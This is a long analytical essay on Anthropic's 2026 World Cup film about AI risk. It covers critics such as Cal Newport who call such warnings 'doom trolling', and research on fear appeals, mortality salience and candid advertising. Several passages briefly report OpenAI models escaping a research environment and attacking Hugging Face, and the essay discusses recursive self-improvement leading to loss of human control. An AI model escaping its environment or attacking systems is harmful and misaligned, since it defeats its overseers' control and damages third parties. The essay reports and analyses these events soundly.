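The objection is strong because most of the damage would fall on people outside the company. If television viewers come to see AI disaster as something AI companies bring up to look responsible, they may also discount warnings from academics and campaigners who have nothing to sell. Anthropic would keep any goodwill the film earned but bear only part of the lost credibility. A company could therefore find such a campaign worthwhile even if it did more harm than good overall.

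A rough test came two months later, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. He evidently expected people to suspect a publicity stunt, since he told them it wasn't one. Some suspected a plot anyway. A column in The Daily Wire, a conservative American outlet, called the affair "an op" and linked it to regulation and control over the economy. But the columnist wrote that the concerns "still should be taken seriously", even if people had raised them for bad reasons.

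Many others believed Coxon. Fortune (2026) wrote that his might be the first AI warning to reach a mainstream audience, and reported that the singer Sheryl Crow had urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. This response would be surprising if the film had badly damaged the public's willingness to listen. More people might have listened without the film, but nobody has measured that.

Several weeks before Anthropic's film came out, a prominent critic had already accused AI companies in *The New York Times* of using doom as publicity, so a half-second picture of graves can have added only a little to that suspicion. Bensinger's objection is more convincing as a rule for the whole industry. If every AI company ran solemn advertisements about catastrophe for several years, viewers might well start ignoring the subject, as they ignore the small print about side effects in an advertisement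 for medicine.

### Fear as a sales pitch

The critic in the *Times* was Cal Newport, a professor of computer science at Georgetown University, who calls this kind of publicity "doom trolling". He was responding to *When AI builds itself*, a report Anthropic published on June 4, 2026. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark described how much of Anthropic's work Claude was already doing. They warned that recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people, might make it easier for humans to lose control.

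In *Dear AI Companies*, a blog post about his article, Newport asked readers to imagine Ford doing the same thing. In his hypothetical, Ford publishes a slick paper warning that its F-150 pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, with an animation of them catching fire one after another. It then explains that it can do nothing about this as long as less cautious car makers exist. Newport thought everyone would find this absurd.

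In an interview for PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026), he suggested several ways fear could help an AI company. It makes the technology "seem more important", so people care less about the company's current revenue. It may attract engineers in San Francisco, where many already talk about AI in this way. It might also persuade a government to write rules that big companies can follow and small ones can't, which is known as regulatory capture. In October, Serazio (2026) similarly argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that extinction warnings can also advertise the technology's extraordinary power.

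Newport's best evidence is about timing. He said AI companies warned for months that white-collar jobs would disappear. When Anthropic and OpenAI began talking to bankers about selling shares, their leaders softened that message and then turned to superintelligence. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, also noted that Amodei and Sam Altman had toned down their warnings about jobs as both companies prepared to go public. Investors would have good reason to worry about a public backlash over jobs. However, a speaker in the July film asks what work would mean if AI took almost all jobs, so Anthropic had not dropped the subject.

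Newport also thought the company had exaggerated the danger of its model Mythos, because it treated the model as too dangerous to release and then released it several weeks later with fairly standard guardrails. He said that people who announce a superweapon can't then put it on sale. He did not think Mythos was a revolutionary advance at finding weaknesses in software. But Favaro and Clark reported that in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to secure important software, Mythos Preview had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. That makes the danger hard to dismiss as a marketing invention, though it doesn't settle how much better the model was than earlier ones.

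Newport himself doubted that the warnings were mainly a sales strategy. He told PBS that "more than any of those other explanations", people in Silicon Valley just talk about AI like this, and that for many of them the belief is almost religious. He also doubted that the companies were playing a clever long game, because they had terrified the whole country. If he is right about the culture, the people giving the warnings mostly believe them and are not cynically trying to sell a product, though they could still be wrong, and reckless about other people's peace of mind.

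The charge fits the June report better than the film, because a salesman could use many of the report's figures unchanged. Favaro and Clark wrote that Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic was adding to its products and systems, and that engineers were producing eight times as much code as before. In one test, Anthropic asked models to speed up a program that trains a small AI. The average speedup rose from about three times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach four times. Anthropic's chief brand and communications officer, Sasha de Marigny, was among those who gave feedback on the draft, but communications staff at most companies would read a report like this before publication.

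But an advertiser would probably have left out the caveats. Favaro and Clark wrote that the eightfold figure was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain, because it counts lines of code and not their quality. They also described a test in which Claude suggested the next step at 129 points where a researcher had gone off course. A second copy of Claude, acting as judge, preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time. They disclosed in a footnote that when the researcher's next step had been good, the judge preferred the model's only about 20% of the time.

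The film is a rather poor advertisement for Claude's power, because it contains no such figures and barely mentions what AI can do. The graves and the question about jobs suggest a very powerful technology, but a viewer would learn nothing about why Claude might be the best example of it.

### What the June report said about a pause

Fortune and Newport described Anthropic's position on slowing down differently, and neither description is quite right. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was "urging an industrywide pause" just as it prepared to go public. Newport's comparison with Ford suggests that Anthropic had shrugged and said nothing could be done.

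Favaro and Clark wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", so that society and alignment research could keep up. They expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did too and everyone could verify it. They also said the company would research how to do this verification.

They gave several reasons for these conditions:

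- A pause would need several well-funded companies, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions.
- Training an AI model is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and the hardware has many other uses.
- A company that secretly carried on could take the lead, so the temptation to cheat would be enormous.
- The agreement would have to settle what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides.

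Anthropic could stop on its own immediately, but Favaro and Clark thought this "accomplishes much less" because it would change which company led without creating a wider process for deciding what to do. They noted that countries had verified arms control treaties before, though building the necessary systems and trust took decades.

Critics also disputed the premise that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful AI. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group of internet policy researchers, said its own research challenged that idea. But the report was not widely dismissed as publicity. A writer at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy think tank, called it significant and arguably the most important development in a month when the US government also ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models.

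### Stop building or stop warning

Newport thinks that if an AI company's leaders believe their products could destroy the economy or the species, they must stop at once and do everything they can to stop their competitors. If they don't believe it, he says, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" to enrich a few stockholders. He calls the practice "morally indefensible" either way.

The comparison with Ford oversimplifies the issue. Ford could remove the danger of its trucks catching fire by no longer selling them, but Anthropic can't remove the danger of a runaway AI by closing, because another company could still build one. The comparison also makes AI companies look better in one respect, since drivers can refuse to buy a truck, while people who never use Claude would still be exposed to an AI that nobody could control.

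Newport rejected the argument about competitors, telling PBS that no accepted principle of product safety lets a company sell something harmful because another country is selling it too. This rule is hard to fault for ordinary products. It is less helpful when the worst harm comes from whichever company develops the technology first, but it rightly requires Anthropic to show that its place among the leading companies makes the outcome safer, not just that it is more worried than its competitors.

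He also leaves out beliefs between the two extremes. An executive might think that there is a 10% chance of disaster and a good chance of curing many diseases, and that taking part makes disaster slightly less likely. That person might be making a terrible mistake, but would be neither a cynic nor somebody who thinks the product will probably kill everyone.

In the comments on Newport's post, one reader raised a different problem, pointing out that fossil fuel companies knew in the 1970s that their business carried grave risks and hid them. Another reader called this a poor comparison, since AI companies advertise the harm. But that difference supports the first reader, because a company that is unwilling to stop can still choose whether to warn people, and keeping quiet about a real danger is worse than warning about it.

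Newport wants AI companies to act like ordinary makers of consumer products, explaining benefits and drawbacks and saying they don't intend to cause existential damage. But people worry that such damage could happen by accident, and hardly anyone accuses Anthropic of intending it, so a promise about intentions wouldn't address their concern. He also wrote that companies could build revolutionary AI products "without any fears" of moving towards massive harm. That claim became harder to accept in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a research environment and attacked Hugging Face.

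### Whether fear sells at all

Other critics think the warnings are bad for business. Gioino (2026) argued in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* that airlines learned long ago not to advertise safety, because the word makes people think of crashes. She cited the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines avoided even pictures of mountains, night flights, large bodies of water and maintenance work. Pan Am nevertheless ran a campaign in the 1980s about how secure it was. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed its Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. According to the security expert Glen Winn, the industry then stopped using the word "safe" for good.

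The airlines' silence about crashes was easier to defend because they had to address safety outside their advertisements. Governments require safety briefings, and inspectors check the planes whatever the advertisements say. AI companies face much less oversight of this kind. Pan Am also told passengers that they were safe, a claim Anthropic's film does not make.

Gioino argues, more usefully, that Anthropic's talk of catastrophic risk worked on engineers, safety researchers, investors and corporate buyers, who took it as a sign of diligence, but led the general public to think that every AI company, Anthropic included, was bringing about a dystopia. This would explain why Newport and Serazio see a sales pitch where she sees a blunder. It also makes the film an odd choice for selling through fear, because a World Cup audience contains many more members of the public than investors or AI engineers.

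### Amodei's reply in August

Amodei addressed some of this in a long post on X on August 15, five weeks after the film came out. Simon Willison copied part of it to his blog the next day, so people sometimes date the post to August 16.

Amodei wrote the post in response to criticism from the investor Gavin Baker on the podcast "All In", not in response to the film, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026). Baker said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. De Marigny called this "complete and utter nonsense". David Sacks, a host of the podcast and President Trump's former adviser on AI, repeated his accusation that Anthropic uses fear to obtain regulation that would shut out competitors.

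Baker also blamed Amodei for the public's dislike of AI, which had contributed to opposition to data centers, and wanted him to present the technology more positively. So when Amodei rejected a "glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin", he was turning down Baker's advice, not judging the film his company had just shown during the World Cup.

He agreed that the public had a negative view of AI, but denied that he or any other AI leader was the main cause. In the passage Willison copied, he wrote that ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the tech industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over", and that the causes go back decades. He thought the promise to cure cancer had become a cliché and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer". In his view, the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet kept their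 big promises, and critics should make that point "instead of all this stuff about messaging and marketing".

Distrust that has existed for decades can't be the whole explanation, because attitudes changed suddenly. Gioino cited a Gallup survey in which nearly half of adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good, up sharply in a year. Trust in how businesses use AI had also fallen after rising for two years. Baker may still be wrong about the cause, since layoffs and plans for data centers had also been in the news.

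Delivering benefits would not answer every worry in the film either. If Claude helped to cure a cancer, that would show that AI is useful and Anthropic had kept a promise, but people would still have good reason to ask who could stop a dangerous system. A very capable AI might make that question more urgent.

Ma also quoted Amodei's conclusion that honesty about risk is right in itself and, for public trust, "no worse than, and may in fact be better than" ignoring the risks. The moral claim holds even if honesty is bad for business, while the claim about public trust is a prediction that researchers can test.

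### How much a self-interested warning is worth

A warning can be true even if Anthropic gains from it. A lock seller who says there have been burglaries on your street may be right, and you can check with the police. But if you can't check, the seller's word deserves less weight than a neighbour's.

An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new technologies are seriously dangerous. An observer with nothing to gain warns about 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and, by mistake, 9 of the 90 safe ones, so half of the observer's warnings are correct. A company that profits from sounding important also warns about 9 of the dangerous ones, but about 54 of the safe ones, so only 9 of its 63 warnings, or about 14%, are correct.

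The general rule, from Bayes' theorem, is:

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if dangerous ÷ chance of a warning if safe)

A commercial motive makes a company more likely to warn when there is no danger, so its warning is weaker evidence. In the example, the warning still raises the estimate slightly, from 10% to 14%. If the company were equally likely to warn whether or not the technology was dangerous, the estimate would stay at 10%. It would fall below 10% only if the company were more likely to warn about safe technologies than dangerous ones, which would be strange. So it is a mistake to conclude that AI must be safe because Anthropic profits from calling it dangerous.

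By this standard, the film should change hardly anyone's estimate of the danger, since its only evidence is that Anthropic chose to show it. The June report deserves more weight, at least where outsiders produced the figures. METR, for example, found that Mythos Preview could work on tasks that take people at least 16 hours. Warnings from people who lose something by speaking deserve still more weight. Coxon left before his shares vested, so his account is better evidence of what AI researchers believe than any advertisement could be.

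### Acts that would cost Anthropic something

Likewise, an action is good evidence of sincerity only if a company that didn't believe its own warnings would be unlikely to take it, usually because it would require too great a sacrifice.

Most of the examples in Anthropic's announcement of the film fail this test. The company mentioned its safeguards against misuse, its research into how models behave, free access to its models for scientists and a fellowship programme with nonprofits. These may all do good, but a company that cared only about sales would also want a reliable product that criminals couldn't easily misuse, and plenty of companies give free products to scientists.

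The conditional offer to pause requires very little sacrifice for now, because competitors have not agreed to stop and nobody can yet check whether they have stopped. The same is true of the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which appeared on July 28 and asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) cites a count of 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including Amodei. Signing did him little harm when so many of his competitors' employees had signed too, but it gave critics something to quote if he later opposed a slowdown.

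Regulation is a better test. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets. These exemptions are a fairly good answer to Sacks, because a company trying to crush start-ups would not want them. They are weaker evidence of sacrifice, since the rules would also bind OpenAI and Google and leave Anthropic in about the same competitive position.

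Anthropic suffered more obvious harm in its dispute with the Pentagon, in which it raised concerns about autonomous weapons and surveillance and was labelled a supply chain risk. Even this evidence is ambiguous, because the dispute also made Claude more popular with consumers. The Council on Foreign Relations noted reports in June that Anthropic had placed engineers at the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, so the company had not given up military and intelligence work.

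On November 30, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. This was probably a greater sacrifice for the company than any of its statements. A longer delay, or one that began when a competitor was ahead, would be even stronger evidence.

Anthropic could also apply the June report's requirements for a credible pause to itself, without waiting for China or OpenAI. It could publish in advance what result would make it stop training a model, what would let it start again, and which outside body would decide. A company that was only pretending to worry would be reluctant to give an outsider that power, because the outsider might use it just before an important release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a commitment to stop alone, which went some way towards this, so dropping that commitment was more damaging than anything in the film.

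None of this would do much to help people who mainly fear losing their jobs. For them, Beer recommended an idea from the investor Mark Cuban, who wanted the heads of AI companies to tour towns that might lose jobs and offer help. Cuban thought it was too late to explain the benefits of AI. Beer added that the tour might even make a great advertisement. That advertisement would be open to the same suspicion as Anthropic's, but the towns would have received help.

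## Evidence on whether frightening or candid advertising works

### No public test of the film

No company that measures advertising, such as System1, iSpot, Kantar or DAIVID, has published results for this film, though iSpot tested an advertisement for the "Keep thinking" campaign in 2025. Anthropic hasn't released audience figures either. STALKR, a company that finds photographs, wrote of several rounds of research before the release but gave no findings, and it may largely have meant searching for photographs.

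Two measurements of World Cup advertising came close to covering Anthropic's film. ExchangeWire's *AB InBev, Lay's, Irn-Bru & Coca-Cola Lead Emotional Ad Rankings* (2026) reported DAIVID's ranking of the tournament's campaigns by the positive emotions they produce, but it was published on June 18, three weeks before Anthropic released the film. DAIVID predicts those emotions with AI software, so even a score for the film would have been an estimate of what viewers felt.

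The research company MarketCast measured advertising during the World Cup final on July 19, which 62.8 million people watched on the American networks Fox and Telemundo. In *The Brands That Cracked World Cup Advertising Effectiveness* (2026), it ranked the 15 English-language advertisements that broke through best, from Red Bull at +19 points to Nike at +5. Claude isn't on the list, which would be a poor result for Anthropic if the film ran during the final, but no published schedule shows that it did.

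MarketCast's description of the viewing conditions is more useful. Advertisers mostly had to use the hydration breaks, which lasted two minutes and ten seconds, when viewers would rather have been watching football. MarketCast concluded that advertisers risk losing these viewers if their commercials require much attention. A 90-second film of unexplained photographs and off-screen questions requires quite a lot of attention, and it would take up more than two thirds of a break.

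Polls and sales figures don't show whether the film worked. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that seven of the ten leading AI brands had lost net trust over the previous year, while Google's Gemini gained six points, but Morning Consult did the polling before the film came out. A later change in trust in Anthropic would be hard to attribute to the film, because the company disclosed its hacking incidents on July 30. A change in downloads of Claude would also be hard to attribute, since Anthropic had restored its best public model eight days before the film's release. Analysts could compare Claude's users just before and just after the Super Bowl, but nobody has published such a comparison for July.

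Likes and comments don't show whether the film changed what people think of Anthropic. The people who comment are unrepresentative, and their reactions to the film may not reflect its effect on their view of the company. Someone who calls it horrifying may still think better of Anthropic for raising the subject, while a viewer who finds it beautiful may already have been paying for Claude. A researcher could measure the effect by showing the film to a random half of a group, showing the other half something else, and then asking everyone the same questions about Anthropic.

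The researcher would also have to decide what the film was for. UVA Darden's *From AI to Americana* (2026), a business school's review of the Super Bowl commercials, warns that people can like an advertisement that fails to achieve its makers' objective. If Anthropic's objective was to collect hard questions, the best measure is how many people sent one in after seeing the film on television. Anthropic could probably estimate that from visits to its website.

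### Fear, and something to do about it

Research on other messages can still test some claims people made about the film. Several critics assumed that frightening people is a poor way to persuade them. Psychologists have studied this question since the 1950s through research on fear appeals, which are messages that try to persuade by showing a threat, usually with a way to avert it.

The best-known account is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. In this model, a person who sees a frightening message first judges how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they then judge whether the remedy works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy).

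An advertisement for smoke alarms illustrates the model. It might tell viewers that house fires kill people, that their own home could catch fire tonight, that an alarm would wake them in time, and that they can screw one to the ceiling in five minutes. A viewer who believes all of this will deal with the danger by buying an alarm. A viewer who believes only the part about the fire sees little they can do about the danger, so the model predicts they will deal with their fear instead, perhaps by changing the channel, deciding that a fire won't happen or concluding that the advertiser is being manipulative.

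The largest test of such theories is *Appealing to Fear* (2015), a meta-analysis in which Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues pooled results from 248 samples in 127 earlier articles, with 27,372 participants. Every study was an experiment comparing people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one, a neutral one or none. The outcome was how far participants' attitudes, intentions or behaviour moved in the direction the message recommended.

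The average effect was d = 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.35. The statistic d measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations. At 0.29, the average person who saw the frightening message was further in the recommended direction than about 61% of the comparison group, where no effect would give 50%. That is modest but real. The size varied with the kind of message and the audience:

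| Studies in the meta-analysis | Average effect (d) | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message says the remedy works or is manageable | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Message doesn't say so | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Remedy needed only once | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Remedy needed repeatedly | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| Text | 0.36 | 0.25 to 0.47 | 93 |
| Pictures or video | 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.31 | 73 |
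| University students | 0.34 | 0.24 to 0.43 | 145 |
| General population | 0.14 | 0.00 to 0.29 | 45 |

The first pair supports a mild version of Witte's idea. Fear worked about twice as well when the message included a believable remedy, but it still worked a little without one. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message or audience for which fear appeals reliably backfired. The intervals for text and video overlap, as do those for students and the public, so these differences could be due to chance. Still, a film shown to the general public falls in the group with the weaker estimated effect in both comparisons.

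*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) used stricter criteria, including only the six experiments it found that varied both the threat and the remedy and then measured behaviour. In these, a threat changed behaviour only when people also had an effective remedy. The two meta-analyses disagree less than they seem to, because most of the 248 samples measured attitudes or intentions, which are easier to shift than behaviour. If the six studies are right, a frightening message without a remedy may change what people say without changing their behaviour.

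The film's closing slogans suggest that a frightened viewer should ask hard questions and keep thinking. Almost anybody can do that, so the film does well on self-efficacy. It does badly on response efficacy, because nobody in it explains how a viewer's question would help anyone hit the brakes. The website offers a little more, since Anthropic promises there to act on people's questions, but a viewer has to go and find it.

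The hopeful half of the advertisement suggests that AI could cure diseases or make somebody a better teacher. Those are reasons to want AI, but they don't make it any safer, so this half doesn't offer a remedy either.

Under Witte's model, some viewers who took the graves seriously would have dismissed the film or attacked the company to get rid of their fear, and many people online did both. This is weak evidence for the model, because people also mock advertisements that don't frighten them. Sam Altman, for example, showed no sign of fear. A test would have to ask viewers how afraid they were and check whether the frightened ones were the most scornful.

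A longer or grimmer cemetery shot probably wouldn't have persuaded more people. Tannenbaum and colleagues found practically no difference between high and moderate levels of fear (d = −0.05), though only 21 samples compared the two, so the confidence interval was wide.

The sender is a bigger problem. Most fear appeals in the research concern topics such as smoking, HIV or road safety, and many are public service announcements. Tannenbaum and colleagues suspected that people would respond less to a warning from a corporation, but too few of the studies described the source for them to check. They had no category for a company warning about its own line of business. The desired outcome is different too. A health agency succeeds if people stop smoking, even if they dislike the agency, whereas Anthropic presumably wanted viewers to think well of it. The meta-analysis is good evidence against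 the claim that fear never persuades, but it can't show that fear makes people trust whoever frightened them.

### Reminders of death

Brian Roemmele, a technology commentator who criticised the film, called mortality salience one of the most robust findings in social psychology. Mortality salience is the state of having been reminded that one will die. According to terror management theory, people in this state cling more firmly to their nation, religion or other beliefs, because these make them feel part of something that will outlast them.

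*Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) describes the usual experiment. Some participants write in detail about their own death, and others write about something neutral, such as watching television. After a distracting task, everyone rates essays that praise or criticise their country. In the classic result, the people who wrote about death like the patriotic essay and its author more than the control group does.

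By 2010, several hundred experiments seemed to support the theory behind Roemmele's argument, and a meta-analysis that year put the average effect at about 0.8, nearly three times the figure for fear appeals. Larger and more careful studies later began failing to reproduce the effect, so his case is weaker now than it would have been then.

The most prominent was Many Labs 4, in which 21 laboratories repeated a 1994 experiment with more than 2,000 participants. To test whether expert help makes a replication succeed, only some of the laboratories received advice from the original researchers. The effect was 0.07, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.17, so it may well be zero. The title on the Center for Open Science's *Many Labs 4* page describes the result as a failure to replicate "With and Without Original Author Involvement".

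Supporters of the theory disputed the method. Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Tom Pyszczynski, who co-founded the theory, pointed out that the project's published plan required at least 40 people in each group, and that some laboratories had fewer. When they excluded those laboratories, they found the effect in the ones that had followed the experts' advice. Their complaint was fair, because publishing a plan is meant to stop researchers from changing the rules after seeing the data.

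But whether the effect holds up depends heavily on which laboratories are included. In *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*, Haaf, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the data under many combinations of inclusion rules and starting assumptions, including ones that favoured the theory's defenders. Most of the analyses gave evidence against the effect. It appeared under only a few sets of rules, so it isn't robust.

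Other replications failed as well. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* (Sætrevik and Sjåstad, 2022) did not find the effect on patriotism in either 101 people in a Norwegian laboratory or 784 Americans online. Treger and colleagues also reported a set of failures. But the psychologist Roy Baumeister, who has argued with the theory's supporters for more than thirty years, says his own laboratory has found the effect over a dozen times.

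Selective publication could explain much of this pattern, since small studies that find an effect are easier to publish than those that find nothing. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) examined a related claim, that reminders of death make people follow whichever social norm is on their mind. The average effect across 64 published and unpublished results was 0.34. Correcting for publication bias gave estimates from −0.36 to 0.15, depending on the method.

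In *Registered Replication Report*, Rife and colleagues (2025) confirmed a narrower finding, that reminding people of death brings thoughts of death to mind. Their experiment had 3,447 participants in 22 laboratories across 11 countries. The cemetery shot could plausibly have the same effect, at least on viewers who noticed it, but it is in doubt whether such thoughts then change anyone's attitudes.

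Even if Roemmele were right about the research, it would be weak evidence about the film. The participants in these experiments spent minutes writing about what would happen to their own bodies, while the film shows strangers' graves for about half a second. The theory also predicts that people will defend what they already value, so the shot could turn one viewer against a technology company and make another, who sees what look like American war graves, feel warmer toward an American company. The critics who found the shot tasteless can make a stronger case without the theory.

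### Admitting drawbacks

The film's admirers claimed that candour makes a company more believable, and researchers have tested this claim. A two-sided message is advertising that admits drawbacks of the product or industry as well as praising it. In the classic example, from the 1960s, the car hire company Avis told customers that it was only number two and therefore tried harder.

People expect advertisers to hide faults. In a 2020 survey by the research company Kantar, advertising was the least trusted source of information about products. So when an advertiser volunteers a fault, people may conclude that it is honest and believe more of its other claims. Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis of two-sided advertising found that admitting faults does make advertisers more credible on average. How much an advertiser gains depends on how much negative information it gives, how important that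 information is to the customer and where it appears in the advertisement.

This is awkward for Anthropic, because the faults that companies usually admit are small. Avis admitted to being second in car hire, which is a much smaller drawback than a technology that might take almost all jobs and might be impossible to stop.

Another meta-analysis, by the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe, distinguishes two-sided messages that raise an objection and answer it from those that only raise it. On public issues, messages that answered the objection were more credible and more persuasive than one-sided messages, while those that left it unanswered were less persuasive and no more credible. In consumer advertising, leaving an objection unanswered did less harm. It made the advertiser more credible but did not make people more likely to be persuaded.

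The film raises objections without answering them, so its effect probably depends on whether viewers take it as an advertisement or as a statement on a public issue. It should gain some credibility and lose nothing as an advertisement for Claude, but do worse than a simple positive message as an argument about AI. It looks more like a statement on a public issue, although Anthropic paid for it as an advertisement.

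The obvious way to improve the advertisement would have been to answer the question about brakes, but Anthropic's answer that summer was a conditional offer to pause, which is hard to fit on a closing card.

It is also debatable whether Anthropic admits anything in the film, since members of the public voice the worries, which are about AI in general. An admission in Eisend's sense would be closer to "we are building this quickly, and we can't promise to stop". Viewers may give a company some credit for broadcasting other people's doubts, but experiments on advertisers who admit their own faults don't measure how much.

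### Warnings about AI

Experiments on messages about AI are fewer and more recent. In the best of them, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly American and some British.

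The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. The headlines were about existential threats from AI for one group, present harms such as bias and misinformation for another, and AI's benefits for the third. The fourth group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, participants also rated how likely these outcomes were and how much they would matter.

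The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently lower concern about present harms, which people thought more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read. The paper's title slightly overstates the evidence, though. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The effect didn't reappear in the third, larger experiment.

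These results are fairly reassuring about the cemetery shot. If five headlines about catastrophe didn't distract people from worrying about their jobs, half a second of gravestones is unlikely to, especially when a question about jobs follows shortly afterwards. However, the headlines imitated *The New York Times*, not a company with something to sell. The experiments also didn't test effects on institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, accepts the result for individuals but points out that concern about existential risk could still draw funding, expertise and regulators' attention away from present harms.

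Campaigners have studied which warnings move people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that jobs and children were the strongest themes and existential risk the weakest. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to imagine and can't see themselves in a story about the end of humanity. Several of them work for organisations that want to mobilise the public about AI, so they had no obvious reason to play down its most dramatic danger. If they are right, the film's question about work was a better choice than its graves, and a question about children's future, like the one in Anthropic's written announcement, might have been better still.

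The evidence closest to the film in time and subject comes from the research firm Engagious, which ran two rounds of focus groups in late July and August 2026. Conservative and liberal men and women turned dials to show their reactions to messages about AI risk as they listened. In the first round, participants heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. According to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

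For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of OpenAI's model escaping from its test environment and attacking Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reported a sizeable persuasive effect, and warnings of catastrophe no longer seemed like fearmongering. That suggests a real incident persuades people more than a chief executive's statements do, and presumably more than an unexplained photograph does. The film came out before the full story of the attack was known, so Anthropic couldn't have used that story.

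Engagious gives no figures for the effect, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, including an admission that the subject sounds like Hollywood. The Hugging Face story may therefore not explain all of the effect. Focus groups are also small, and participants know they are being asked for their opinions, unlike most people who see an advertisement during a hydration break.

Engagious's most successful script moved from present problems to the Hugging Face attack, then to future catastrophe, and finished with things the government could do, such as testing AI systems and requiring a "kill switch". Witte would recommend much the same order, with the remedy at the end. Anthropic's film ends with hopes for AI instead. Engagious also tested an optimistic script that argued against regulation, and participants didn't believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy.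 The speaker in the film who says "maybe" about cures is probably more believable than that script, but cures were a riskier subject than they might appear.

The firm also found that the message "AI is making people dumber" was unconvincing, because people who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber. They worried about children instead. This may count slightly in the film's favour, since the film leaves out the common fear of losing the ability to think.

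In April 2026, Meijuan Zhang ran an experiment with 635 Chinese adults to test whether people respond differently to the same warning about AI when only the named sender changes. Each person looked for 40 seconds at an imitation social media post about a risk from AI, attributed to scientists, a government, an AI company, traditional media, a popular science commentator or an AI. Zhang measured how credible people found the post, how much they feared AI, and their trust in AI before and after. The public description of the data, *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), gives the design but not the results.

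Zhang tested two kinds of risk and six senders, which left only about 53 people for each combination, too few to detect a small difference. Attitudes to AI in China may also differ from those of Americans watching football. The same design would still work with Anthropic's film, and would cost far less than showing it during a World Cup quarter-final. One group could watch the film as broadcast, another without the cemetery shot, and a third with a charity's name at the end in place of Claude's.
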